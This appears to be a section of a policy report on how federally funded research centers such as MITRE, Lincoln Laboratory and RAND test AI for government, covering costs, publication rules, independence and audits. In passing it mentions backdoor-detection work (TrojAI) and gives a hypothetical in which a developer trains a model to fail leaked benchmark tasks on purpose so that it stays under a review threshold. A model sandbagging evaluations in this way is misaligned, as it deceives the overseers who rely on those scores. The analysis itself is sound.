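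The task force aimed its recommendations mainly at study centers like RAND's and systems engineering centers like MITRE's, and put off judging laboratories such as Lincoln and the Software Engineering Institute. Its criticism also seems to apply most to MITRE in AI testing, because a company could plausibly do many of the assessments that MITRE's lab offers, while few could replace Lincoln's radar work.

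PSC has repeated this complaint since. Its 2012 white paper, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, asked Congress and agencies to reassess the centers' role and increase competition. In a letter to congressional appropriators, PSC (2019) argued that companies could do some of the work as well or better for much less money, and that awards without bidding hurt small businesses.

The cost of using these centers is hard to judge. The Software Engineering Institute had $83.7 million in defense funding in fiscal 2021 and did 203 staff-years of technical work, or about $412,000 per staff-year, including support staff and overhead. To tell whether that is expensive, an agency would need a company's price for the same test, which it rarely has if it never asks for bids.

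### Cleared buildings and computing

Even PSC has acknowledged that FFRDCs have laboratories and specialized test facilities beyond those of the government and its for-profit contractors. Lincoln is the clearest example, with its classified work, research aircraft and supercomputer. MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox is a weaker example because it has no announced approval for classified data.

Many of Lincoln Laboratory's buildings were over 60 years old in 2018, and MIT considered more than half of those substandard. The laboratory stands on government land, so its new buildings have to compete with barracks, hospitals and runways for military construction money. Officials at another center told GAO that defense sponsors had sometimes been slow or unable to provide secure facilities. An agency that chooses a center for its cleared space should therefore check that the space exists and has room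 for the test.

### Staff who know the sponsor's systems

MITRE has run the Federal Aviation Administration's research center since 1990, so it could build its ALUE benchmark without first learning how pilots and controllers talk, as a company new to aviation would have had to.

CERT's knowledge was limited in the Hugging Face case, where it needed the company's help to identify the affected versions correctly. Developers of frontier models likewise know their models far better than any defense laboratory does.

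England's task force worried that the centers might fall behind in software, where companies were moving fastest. Kaminski answered that the department used the centers to judge companies' inventions, not to replace them. His answer is only partly reassuring for AI, because testers who don't keep up with new models may choose outdated tests.

A center that knows its sponsor well is also likely to get requests that have little to do with its original purpose. Critics call this *mission creep*. In 1995 a task force on the Energy Department's laboratories warned that the labs' skills should not be "a license to expand" into fields that others already covered well. ALUE seems a reasonable extension of an aviation center's work, but MITRE's newer work helping manufacturers adopt AI is harder to connect with the cybersecurity center it grew out of.

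Sponsors approve a center's work and can refuse what doesn't fit, but this limits extra work only when someone other than the sponsor asks for it. The Energy Department has a firmer check, because it requires an in-depth review when work for outsiders at one of its science laboratories exceeds a set share of the laboratory's budget.

### The ceiling on staff-years

Congress also limits the *staff-years of technical effort* that defense FFRDCs can spend on the Defense Department's work each year, and the department divides the total among its ten centers. A staff-year was 1,810 hours of paid technical work in the definition England gives, which includes consultants the center hires but not secretaries and other support staff. In fiscal 1996, Lincoln's share was 920 staff-years and the Software Engineering Institute's was about 155.

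Once a center has used its share of staff-years for the fiscal year, an agency can't buy more. The Software Engineering Institute's 203 staff-years in fiscal 2021 covered 195 defense projects, or about one staff-year per project. Suppose the Army asks the institute in April to test a vehicle detector, and the job needs six engineers for six months, or three staff-years. If the institute has only one staff-year left, the test has to wait until the new fiscal year starts in October, even if the Army can pay the full price, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

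The ceiling does delay work, though there is no public count of the AI tests affected. The institute's officials told GAO that they turned down many requests from defense programs because of it. Pentagon officials said demand significantly exceeded the limit and that they had to push work into later years because nobody else could legally and competently do it. PSC's members would dispute that nobody else could do the work. Gallo found the ceiling still in force in May 2026.

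The ceiling on hours is meant to make the Defense Department reserve its centers for its most important work. This works only if officials rank requests carefully, and the Defense Business Board found it unclear how rigorously the department allocated the hours.

The limit on defense centers' staff hours doesn't cover their work for other departments, so who pays for a classified review of a frontier model could matter. If the National Security Agency hired Lincoln Laboratory to check a test, the hours would count toward the limit, but they probably wouldn't if Homeland Security paid for the same check. The limit also applies only to FFRDCs, so the university-affiliated Applied Physics Laboratory could take some of the work that exceeds it.

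The ceiling also favors automated tests, because it counts staff hours but not computing time. A month of watching soldiers use a robot takes up far more of a center's allowance than a benchmark that runs overnight. That could lead agencies to neglect tests with real operators, which catch problems that automated tests miss.

### What government staff and companies did in 2025 and 2026

A recent NIST program partly tests whether agencies have good alternatives to these centers. NIST started the program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026 using its own staff. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST compares them on data that it keeps hidden, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. The first of four phases has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).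 NIST planned to accept very few other tests and models while it worked out its procedures.

NIST had already run TrojAI's sealed server, so its staff can handle this kind of test. However, the new program is small and voluntary, and there is no public evidence that it uses classified data. Government staff have also done some restricted AI testing, such as the Army laboratory's study of soldiers' trust in armed robots.

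In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds AI tests for government and business, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark and the first to come out of a research agreement with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. The government chose the subject, and Scale produced 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

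DualChem shows that the government can get a specialized test without a center. Developing it wasn't especially fast, since Scale and the government had announced their partnership 20 months earlier. Scale also has ties to the industry it tests, because Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. If the government used DualChem scores to decide which models could go on sale, Scale would be grading its part-owner's competitors. This matters less while officials use the benchmark only for information, and Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government has to interpret the results and make the decisions.

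A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton came even closer to what the classified review is meant to measure. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network and scored them using the network's logs, not the models' own claims. Each model's overall score is the average of its scores for finding software flaws and for how far its attack got. Anthropic's Mythos scored 74 and 86, for an average of 80. In the original round, only one model could carry out a complete attack by itself, but all except one got into the network. Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised the rankings.

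MITRE's simulated network measures similar skills, but Booz Allen has published results for much newer models. This supports the critics' view that companies can do work that agencies might assume needs a center. However, Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government, so an alarming score is good for its business. It also uses the results to urge the country to speed up its use of AI in cyber offense and defense. The log-based scoring makes the results more credible, but an agency would still want someone with less to gain to repeat the test before acting on the results.

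### Which tests call for a center

Agencies have the strongest reason to use a center when a test needs several of its advantages at once, because any one of them, such as higher pay or a cleared room, is usually available elsewhere.

| Kind of test | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rival suppliers' secret products on classified data | A center | The tester needs everyone's secrets and must have nothing to sell |
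| Building test tools that many defense programs will use for years | A center | The work needs continuity and knowledge of the sponsor's systems |
| Scoring volunteers' models on hidden but unclassified data | Government staff | NIST already does this, and the scoring is largely automatic |
| Writing a specialized benchmark for commercial models | A company or university | Subject experts matter more than privileged access |
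| Repeating an established test on each new version of a system | Agency staff or a company | The work is routine and would use up a center's limited hours |

The 1984 policy letter that led to today's federal rule excluded organizations "primarily engaged in routine quality control and testing" from FFRDC status. Centers can still run tests, but routine testing evidently wasn't meant to be their main work.

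Testing frontier models for cyberattack skill belongs partly in the first row and partly in the last. The people who check the classified benchmark need secret knowledge of real attacks and must have no stake in any developer's sales. Running the benchmark on each new model is mostly routine work that cleared government staff could do without using up a center's staff-years.

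## What the centers publish and what stays closed

In defense work, the government office that paid for a sensitive test, rather than the engineers who ran it, usually decides who may read the results, whether or not they are classified.

### How a result gets out

Suppose engineers at Lincoln Laboratory have tested a vehicle detector for the Army and want to present the unclassified results at a conference. Their work falls under a standard contract clause that bars a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, to anyone outside its own organization. The clause exempts information that is already public, fundamental research, and anything the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, has approved in writing. The current version of the clause is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal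 Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that revised the department's contracting rules on information security.

The clause goes into any defense contract that will give the contractor unclassified information that may be sensitive and unsuitable for public release. Most AI testing for the military probably meets that condition. The clause doesn't apply to RAND's donor-funded studies because they aren't done under a defense contract.

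The engineers' request to the contracting officer must identify the exact information, the medium and the purpose, and it must arrive at least 10 business days before the planned release. The clause sets no time limit for the officer's answer, so the engineers can miss the conference if the reply is slow.

The paper also needs a security and policy review, which the department requires before releasing any of its information. The Army arranges the preliminary reviews. The final one is done by Army public affairs staff or by the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, whose mandatory checks cover official work by both the government and the defense industry, according to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021). If the reviewers refuse, there is an appeals process.

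### Who can read what

The paper then gets a distribution statement, a marking that specifies who may receive it. The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) requires one on all new technical information, including software and data sets, so the Army's test images need one too. The office that sponsored the work chooses one of six statements.

| Statement | Who may have the document without asking | Can "test and evaluation" be the reason? |
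|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | No |
| B | Employees of federal executive agencies | Yes |
| C | Those employees, and federal contractors who need it for their contracts | No |
| D | Defense Department staff, and defense contractors who need it for their contracts | No |
| E | Defense Department staff only | Yes |
| F | Only people the sponsoring office or a higher defense authority approves | Yes |

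The letters are not in strict order from most open to most closed. A NIST employee can read a document marked B but not one marked D, while a MITRE engineer on a defense contract may be able to read D but not B.

The department lists "test and evaluation" as a reason for limiting a document's distribution when disclosing results could unfairly help or hurt a product's manufacturer. Documents limited for this reason can carry only distribution statement B, E or F, all of which exclude contractors. Because FFRDCs are contractors, the rule, read literally, would stop MITRE from seeing Lincoln's report on the Army's detector unless the Army office agreed, even if MITRE were about to test the same product.

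Reports are also restricted by default, since the department's technical library treats unmarked ones as Statement E. A statement stays in force until the sponsoring office changes it, even after the document is declassified. But the office must reconsider Statement F every five years, and if it doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the document can go to others in the department under Statement E.

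Even when an unclassified evaluation of military equipment carries a restrictive marking, the department's instruction gives officials no authority to withhold it from the public unless another rule exempts it. They also cannot use the instruction to withhold information from Congress or from another agency that needs it for official work. A reader who knows a report exists can therefore request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the office must change the marking to match the outcome.

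The instruction does not cover communications intelligence or code-breaking, and the director of the National Security Agency can exempt other categories. The results of the classified review of frontier models may therefore fall outside this system.

### The exemption for fundamental research

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union was significant, but that universities and open publication contributed little to it. President Reagan's administration responded in 1985 with a directive on federally funded fundamental research that is still the basis of federal policy on publishing such research. Under the directive, results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work instead of inventing a lesser restriction.

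The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research and the development, production and use of products. The Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), a memo by the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, ties the definition to the type of funding. Work funded as basic research counts as fundamental wherever it takes place, while work funded as applied research counts only if a university does it on campus.

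Most AI assurance work for the military fails this test for several reasons. It usually concerns a particular product, and its funding often comes from later budget categories that pay for development and testing. MITRE and RAND are not universities. Lincoln is part of one but is on government land, so its applied research probably doesn't count as on-campus work. Testing a military system is largely meant to show how well it performs, and the memo also excludes the rare applied project that is highly likely to disclose this, if the contract records the restriction.

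The contract clause adds two more conditions. The project can't involve unclassified technical information that the Department of Defense requires contractors to protect, which rules out a test on restricted images. The contracting officer must also declare in writing that the work is fundamental research. Under the department's guidance, this has to happen when the project is added to the contract, so engineers can't claim the exemption after they get an interesting result.

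Carter's memo lets officials leave later-stage research unrestricted, so work outside the exemption can still be published. Fundamental research is normally published, while publication of most assurance work depends on whether the sponsor agrees.

### Reading the markings on two documents

The footer on MITRE's August 2024 overview slides for its assurance lab reads "Approved for public release. Distribution unlimited", followed by the number 24-01019-7. It has no letter code, sponsor or contract number, so it doesn't show whether MITRE alone or one of the agencies it works for cleared the slides. The slide about the hospital robot has a different number, 24-1018, so that case seems to have been cleared separately and added to the set.

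The slides name no outside company or product, so a hospital considering buying an AI microscope couldn't tell whether it was the one MITRE had found fault with.

The other document comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit whose codes center is a candidate for the frontier model review. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) follows the defense format exactly. Distribution Statement A appears on the cover and in block 12 of the standard form at the back. The paper names the Pentagon testing office that paid for it, gives the contract and project numbers, and includes a notice that its findings are not the department's official position. The form lists the report type as "Draft Final", so a later version may exist.

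This paper's sponsor is much easier to trace than that of MITRE's slides, but the paper discusses how to test and contains no test results. Sparrow and colleagues argue that scores from trial missions are not enough, because nobody can test even a representative sample of the situations an autonomous system may meet. They say testers also need instruments inside the software to find out whether it misread the scene, reasoned badly or chose the wrong action.

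The paper's examples of the problem are Tesla cars that hit stationary fire trucks and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, with details taken from news reports. These civilian accidents were already public, so there was no obstacle to publishing them. The paper may well draw on its authors' experience with military systems, but readers can't check that experience.

### What the five organizations publish

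The table sorts the better-known public AI work of the five organizations. It is not a complete list of what they have released.

| Organization | Methods | Software | Guidebooks and reference works | Benchmarks | Results on named systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Assurance process | ALUE code | ATLAS catalog of attacks | ALUE, OCCULT | Scores for commercial language models |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Robustness testing | Responsible AI Toolbox, MAITE | Tutorials for its tools | Little, if any | An IBM chip, without figures |
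| Applied Physics Laboratory | Analysis of what makes backdoors detectable | TrojAI test software, with partners | Little, if any | TrojAI's test models, with partners | Scores for research teams' detectors |
| Software Engineering Institute | Advice on cyber tests, with OpenAI | FLARE-AI | CaTE guidebook | Little, if any | Security flaws in commercial products |
| RAND | Attack-planning experiment | Little, if any | Security levels for model weights | Biology tasks for AI agents | Tests of frontier models; the 2024 study withheld their names |

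All five centers publish methods, and most publish software or reference works. These are comparatively easy to release because a method reveals little about any one product. Benchmarks are less common.

The last column is fuller than one might expect, but everything in it is a commercial product or a research prototype. Numerical scores are nearly absent for named systems that the military or an intelligence agency uses. Taxpayers, soldiers and rival suppliers would probably most want to see those scores, and the rules on test results and military performance protect them most heavily.

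### When good news gets out more often

If officials release some results and not others, the published ones can give a false picture even when each of them is accurate. Let p be the share of all results that are favorable to the tested system. Suppose officials release a share f of the favorable results and a share u of the unfavorable ones. The favorable share of what the public sees is then

pf / (pf + (1 − p)u)

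In a hypothetical example, officials release 40 percent of favorable test results but only 10 percent of unfavorable ones. If 50 of 100 tests go well, the public sees 20 favorable results and 5 unfavorable ones. Readers may then conclude that the systems pass 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent.

Publishing more results doesn't help if the ratio of f to u stays the same. If officials doubled both rates, readers would see 50 results, and 80 percent of them would still be favorable. Readers also can't calculate the true share of favorable results without knowing the ratio. If the published share is 80 percent, the true share is 80 percent if officials release both kinds at the same rate, 50 percent if they release favorable results at four times the rate of unfavorable ones, and about 29 percent if they release them at ten times the rate.

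This can happen without anyone trying to mislead. Officials may withhold information about vulnerabilities, and a failed test is more likely than a successful one to reveal a vulnerability. A bad score is also more likely to hurt the manufacturer. But officials may also have reason to withhold a very good score, because it could show an enemy what a weapon can do, and because the rule on test results covers unfair advantages to a manufacturer as well as disadvantages.

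Nobody outside the government knows how often the results of successful and unsuccessful AI tests are released. Neither the Defense Department nor the five organizations appear to have published how many tests they finished, how many succeeded, and how many of each kind they released. The review office's records wouldn't be enough to calculate these rates, since they would omit results that engineers never submitted.

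MITRE's lab has described its findings from three of its five pilots, and all three descriptions include faults or hazards. This tiny sample is some evidence against the suspicion that only good news is published. But MITRE hasn't described how the other two pilots went, so the sample can't be used to estimate f or u. The descriptions also suggest that MITRE publishes bad news after removing the product's name.

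The Software Engineering Institute's vulnerability notes have the opposite bias. They report only flaws, so f is zero, which makes the favorable share zero no matter how good most AI products are.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy keeps test items from leaking and distorting scores. On a hypothetical benchmark with 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, a model that can do half the tasks would score 50. If 20 tasks had leaked into its training data, it might solve all 20 and half of the remaining 80, for a score of 60. An agency choosing a tool would then overrate the model. In the frontier model review, a developer might prefer a low score, because a model that reaches the threshold faces a delay. If the developer had the same 20 tasks, it could take a model that can do 70 percent of the tasks and train it to fail those 20 on purpose. The model would then score 56 and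 avoid the delay.

Attackers can also use published weaknesses, and the risk is greater for AI than for most equipment. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. An enemy who learns that a certain paint pattern fools one drone can expect it to fool every copy. Soldiers differ from one another, so a trick that works on one may not work on the next.

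The shared failures are also a reason to have more people look for mistakes, because an error the testers miss affects every copy. Hugging Face could get CERT/CC to correct the list of affected versions in its note because the note was public. A supplier might never see the same mistake in a report marked E.

Outsiders cannot repeat a closed test. Without the test images, for example, a second laboratory cannot find out whether a low score came from a poor detector or from badly labeled images.

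The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test items and specific weaknesses, and much weaker for the method, the number of examples or the fact that a test took place. But a document takes the most restrictive marking that any part of it needs, so one sensitive table can restrict a long report that is otherwise harmless.

### Middle courses

The simplest remedy is to separate the sensitive pages. The Department of Defense already tells offices to put them in a detachable annex when possible, and to write titles and abstracts for the widest audience. For the Army's detector, the main report could explain the scoring, give the number of images and state whether the detector met its requirement in fog. The annex would hold the images and the exact failure rates. Even a public abstract would help, because other agencies would know the report exists and could request it.

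Testers can also publish the method and withhold the data, as TrojAI did during its contest. Outsiders can then find faults in the scoring, though not in the hidden labels. Officials can make this easier from the start by declaring part of the work fundamental research in the contract and leaving the rest under the usual restrictions. For example, a university team could openly develop a test for vehicle detectors, and cleared staff could then run it on the Army's images.

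Summaries are easier to clear for release, but they are also easier to slant. A sentence such as "the system performed well in most conditions" gives readers nothing to check. Sponsors could limit the effect of slanting by publishing each year how many tests they finished, how many met their requirements, and how many they released from those that did and those that didn't. Readers could then calculate f and u without learning any single system's weaknesses. The counts might have to combine several programs, because a count covering only one test would reveal its result.

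Delayed release suits AI better than most military technology because AI models go out of date so quickly. A five-year-old score for a detector the Army has since replaced would be of little use to an enemy, but it could still show whether the testers were right if someone compared their forecast with the detector's later performance in service. Defense offices are supposed to have a procedure for reviewing restricted documents and lifting the restrictions when conditions permit. But the instruction sets no general expiry date, so release depends on someone having time to do the review.

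The Pentagon has acknowledged a similar problem with secret documents. In October 2026 it announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification, and a memo on the program attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification and declassification procedures (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Such software might review old test reports faster than people can, but it could also speed up restriction if officials use it mainly to mark new documents.

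## How independent the centers are of their sponsors

A sponsor can influence a center's work in several ways, and a center may have its own reason to favor a product. Suppose the Army has told Congress that its new vehicle detector works and then pays a center to test it. If the center's own engineers helped design the detector, the center has a *stake in the product*. The Army can *pick the question*, for example by asking only about clear weather. It may be able to *change the finding* by pressing the engineers to write "needs more work in fog" instead of "fails in fog", though it has little need to do so if it can withhold the report. It can *control release* by restricting the report to defense staff, and it can *end the funding* by giving the next job to another laboratory.

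A center can be free on one of these points and tightly bound on another, so calling it "independent" means little without saying in what respect.

### Scoring the five organizations

Sponsors choose most of the questions their centers study. From fiscal 2013 to 2017, the Defense Department's five study centers, three of them RAND's, started about 600 projects a year for the department. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) reports that the department requested about 93 percent of these. This is reasonable, since an agency sponsors a center to get its own questions answered, but the center may never receive a question that the agency would rather not ask.

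Safeguards against commercial bias can give a sponsor more power over its center. Defense officials told GAO that a sponsor has some control over its center's business affairs, which can limit conflicts of interest. This control probably does limit them, but it also makes it harder for the center to find other customers if their relationship breaks down.

In the table, "high" means the organization is largely free on that point, and "low" means it largely isn't. The scores are judgments based on public evidence. RAND has two rows because its donor-funded teams work under different terms from its federal centers.

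| Organization | No stake in the product | Picks the question | Has the last word on the finding | Controls release | Could survive losing a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Medium: no shareholders, but it builds AI and offers to test companies' products | Medium: sponsors assign the centers' work, but MITRE seems to have paid for its own AI lab | Unknown | Medium: it publishes benchmarks but needs permission for most defense work | Medium: six centers with several sponsors |
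| Lincoln Laboratory | Medium: it builds prototypes for the department it advises | Low: the sponsor approves each defense project | Unknown | Low: most defense work needs permission | Low: 94 percent of its money comes from the Defense Department |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | Medium: it does engineering for weapons programs, but had no detector to promote in TrojAI | Medium: looser approval and more freedom to compete | Unknown | Low: TrojAI was open because IARPA wanted it to be | Medium: several large government customers |
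| Software Engineering Institute | High: it sells no AI products, though it wrote a paper with OpenAI | Low for defense projects, high for CERT/CC's choice of cases | Unknown for defense projects | Low for defense projects, medium for security flaws | Low: it depends mainly on the Defense Department |
| RAND's federal centers | High: they produce only studies | Low: sponsors request most projects | Unknown, though some unwelcome findings have reached sponsors | Low: the Army withheld a study of Iraq | Medium: four centers with several sponsors |
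| RAND's donor-funded teams | Medium: some donors have invested in AI developers | High, within the subjects that donors will fund | High, by RAND's own account | High | Unknown: RAND doesn't publish how much each donor gives for AI |

The most important question about the centers' independence is whether sponsors influence their findings, and there is little public evidence on it. CERT/CC kept its warning about Hugging Face's library after the company objected, but Hugging Face wasn't paying for the work, so the case doesn't show how CERT/CC would respond to a sponsor's objection. Nobody publishes the drafts that sponsors see, so outsiders can't tell what changed before the final report.

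MITRE might deserve a lower score on its stake in products. John Weiler, who heads an industry group, the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, told Federal News Network that MITRE had advised agencies and then bid on the work that followed. Companies that compete for such work have an interest in making this complaint. If MITRE did bid, the legality would depend partly on whether the bid came from the research center or from the corporation that runs it.

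### Steady money and candor

The federal rule treats a long relationship as helping a center stay objective. A center with a five-year agreement is freer to displease its sponsor than a consulting firm that must win its next contract within months. MITRE adds in its primer that nonprofits, which have no investors to please, run most of the centers.

Lincoln Laboratory could hardly replace the Defense Department, whereas a firm with twenty clients can lose one and carry on. Many of Lincoln's engineers have clearances and skills that suit one customer. Even if nobody threatens them, they can work out which results cause trouble.

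Both arguments can be right, because the first is about how long the funding lasts and the second is about how many sponsors provide it. But a five-year agreement doesn't guarantee five years of funding, which weakens the first argument. Agencies assign and pay for work project by project, so a sponsor can keep the agreement and stop ordering work.

In 2013, *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?*, a study by RAND's Project Air Force, concluded that building one fighter for several military services had not been cheaper than building separate ones. The Air Force was buying the F-35, a joint fighter, at the time. RAND published the study, and the Air Force still sponsors the center. The same year, another RAND center found that the Defense Department needed to re-examine its assumptions about what new weapons would cost and how well they would work. Officials told GAO that the study contributed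 to changes in policy, management and training.

The Army treated a RAND study of the planning for postwar Iraq very differently. In 2005, RAND delivered a secret version and an unclassified one that its researchers hoped to publish. The study criticized the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies, and the Army kept it from the public, as the New York Times reported in February 2008 after obtaining a draft. RAND published a version later that year. The Army still sponsors the center that wrote the study, so RAND could give the Army its views without losing the contract, though it couldn't publish them for about three years.

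An older case fits the pessimistic view better. During the Vietnam War, RAND interviewed Viet Cong prisoners and defectors for the Pentagon, and the first researchers described a disciplined and committed enemy. Leon Gouré, who took over the project in the mid-1960s, told officials that air power was wearing down the enemy's morale, which the Air Force was glad to hear. Some of his colleagues thought the interviews didn't support this. Mai Elliott, who had worked on the interviews, describes this in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), which RAND itself published.

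None of these cases involved testing AI, and they are not a fair sample. A newspaper got a draft of the Iraq study, which is how outsiders learned that the Army was holding it back. If researchers soften a conclusion before writing it down, no draft exists that could reveal the change. The cases show that a center can give its sponsor bad news and keep its contract, but not how often centers withhold such news.

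### Renewal without competition

Project Air Force began at Douglas Aircraft in 1946, and RAND has run it since becoming a separate corporation in 1948. The Defense Department has historically awarded contracts for its centers without competition. Before each renewal, the sponsor must consider who else could do the work. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) examined how sponsors had done this for all ten defense centers.

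To assess alternatives to their centers, most sponsors relied on people who already used or managed them. The Software Engineering Institute's sponsor surveyed 91 offices that had requested work and asked what other sources they had looked into first. Some had searched the internet or called organizations they knew, and concluded that there was no feasible alternative. MITRE's defense sponsor also surveyed major users. For RAND's National Defense Research Institute, the sponsor's management team did the analysis. Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor used a panel of independent technical experts. This method is more convincing because offices that have already chosen a center are unlikely to report that they chose badly.

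The most thorough search for alternatives to a center involved the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the Navy's study center. A company hired by the Navy found 1,645 candidates and narrowed them to 21. All 21 had the skills and experience for work in their own fields, but only CNA had every skill in one organization, so the Navy chose CNA again.

An incumbent is almost certain to pass that test, because a center that has served one customer for decades has grown to fit that customer's needs, and no newcomer will have the same combination of skills. One sponsor justified a renewal by citing expertise the center had built up over almost 70 years, which no competitor could match without being given the work. In six of the ten justifications GAO read, sponsors acknowledged that others could meet some of the requirements. Those sponsors could have split off that part of the work and opened it to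 bids.

Evidence of past success can be just as one-sided. In its 2015 review of Project Air Force, the Air Force highlighted 28 of the 207 projects that RAND had completed over five years. An Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples itself, and RAND would probably not have included a study that had angered senior officers.

An agency can also keep a center and change its operator. The Energy Department announced in 2003 that it would open the contract for running Los Alamos to bids, according to a news report that Gallo cites. Competition might lower costs or improve management, but it wouldn't necessarily make a center more candid, because an operator facing a rival bid has a good reason not to embarrass the agency that will choose the winner.

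### The cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began canceling contracts across the government. It counted 11 terminated MITRE contracts worth $28.5 million (JoJack, 2025, *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*). The contracts came from health, tax, benefits and homeland security offices, among others. The New York Times had found that DOGE's figures were often wrong, so the total is approximate.

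That April, MITRE gave notice that it would lay off 442 people in Virginia. The canceled contracts can explain only part of this, because their $28.5 million was just over 1 percent of the roughly $2.4 billion that MITRE's six centers spent in fiscal 2024. MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, said in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) that some of the jobs were in consulting work that MITRE had drifted into over the years, and that the new administration's priorities had reduced the work MITRE expected. He wanted to return to running the centers and "hard engineering", and said that it wasn't MITRE's role to act like a consulting firm or a "job shop".

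MITRE had about 10,000 workers in April, according to JoJack, and about 8,000 by September, according to Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025). Both numbers are round, but the gap of about 2,000 is much larger than the 442 layoffs.

MITRE also came within a day of losing its contract for CVE, the public list of software flaws that supplies the numbers in CERT/CC's notes. On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA, which pays for the list, then extended the contract by 11 months. Some board members announced a foundation to take over the program because they thought a list used around the world shouldn't depend on a single government. The program was still assigning numbers in August 2026, when the Hugging Face flaw got one.

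None of this appears to have been punishment for a finding. DOGE was cutting contracts throughout the government, and Peters blamed drift and changed priorities. CVE lists flaws in companies' software, so an official angry about a test of a government system would be unlikely to target it. Still, agencies don't have to explain publicly why they stop ordering work, and a center hoping for new orders has little reason to complain.

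The cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office are harder to judge. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced its civilian staff from 118 to 30, left it with 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended all its contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) had provided much of that support. Its president, Norton Schwartz, told employees that the department was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office and that IDA could not keep all its staff, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. MITRE also had contracts with the office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

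Hegseth called much of the office's work redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. But a defense official told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the administration was worried about what the office might find in overseeing Golden Dome, the president's missile defense program. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the cut "appears retaliatory". The official was anonymous and Reed is an opponent of the administration, so their claims are suggestive but not proof.

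Even if they were right, the dispute was over the testing office's decisions about what to oversee, and there is no public sign that an IDA finding provoked it. That made little difference to IDA's analysts. The Defense Department had sponsored the institute since 1956, yet one memo ended all its work for the office within days. A center can therefore lose work because of its customer's disputes, even when nobody has objected to its own research.

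### What the audits found

GAO has audited these arrangements several times. Three of the audits, from 2019, 2022 and 2024, looked at conflicts of interest, yearly performance reviews and feedback from users.

For the 2019 audit, GAO totaled the Defense Department's payments to all ten of its centers but concentrated on the five that produce studies. It read their agreements and policies, interviewed officials and staff, and examined 22 projects. All five centers had conflict-of-interest policies in line with federal and department rules. Most of the examples of conflicts involved employees' personal interests. One RAND employee inherited stock during a project and sold it, and another left a project because of a spouse's commercial work in the same area.

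GAO found that the Defense Department did not track whether it carried out the centers' recommendations, though Project Air Force had begun keeping its own record in 2015. A sponsor can therefore accept an unwelcome report and do nothing about it, and the department may not notice if this happens repeatedly.

The 2022 audit covered all ten defense centers. Sponsors assessed performance every year, nearly always by surveying the offices that had requested the work. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees the program, was guaranteed to see performance information only in the comprehensive reviews, which can be five years apart. GAO recommended requiring sponsors to share performance information with that office every year, and the department agreed. The recommendation was still open in GAO's last update, with the new policy under review as of June 2025.

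This gap matters more for RAND than for MITRE's defense center, Lincoln or the Software Engineering Institute. The sponsor's representatives for those three work in the research and engineering office, so that office should already have their results. RAND's centers answer to other parts of the department.

Customer surveys also have a drawback that better data sharing wouldn't fix, which is that a low score could reflect either poor work or an accurate finding that the customer didn't like. The surveys can cover the working relationship and responsiveness as well as technical quality, and one sponsor told GAO that a score of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion of whether the center needs to correct something. If a center finds that the Army's detector fails in fog, for example, the detector's program manager may be the one who fills in the survey.

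GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) found problems with the Department of Homeland Security's user surveys for two centers, run by RAND and MITRE. GAO sampled 118 of 732 orders for work over nine years. Between 43 and 100 percent of users had answered the surveys, depending on the center and the year, and the department hadn't checked whether the missing answers distorted the results. If 43 of 100 users reply and 39 are satisfied, the survey shows 91 percent satisfaction, but the true figure could be anywhere from 39 to 96 percent. The department also hadn't fully analyzed users' written comments, where a complaint about a slanted report would most likely appear.

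GAO made eight recommendations, and all are still open. In January 2026 the department awarded a new contract for one of the two centers. The contract requires the contractor to look for overlap between its proposed projects and other work in the department. GAO didn't consider this enough, because the department's science office still doesn't have to check for overlap itself.

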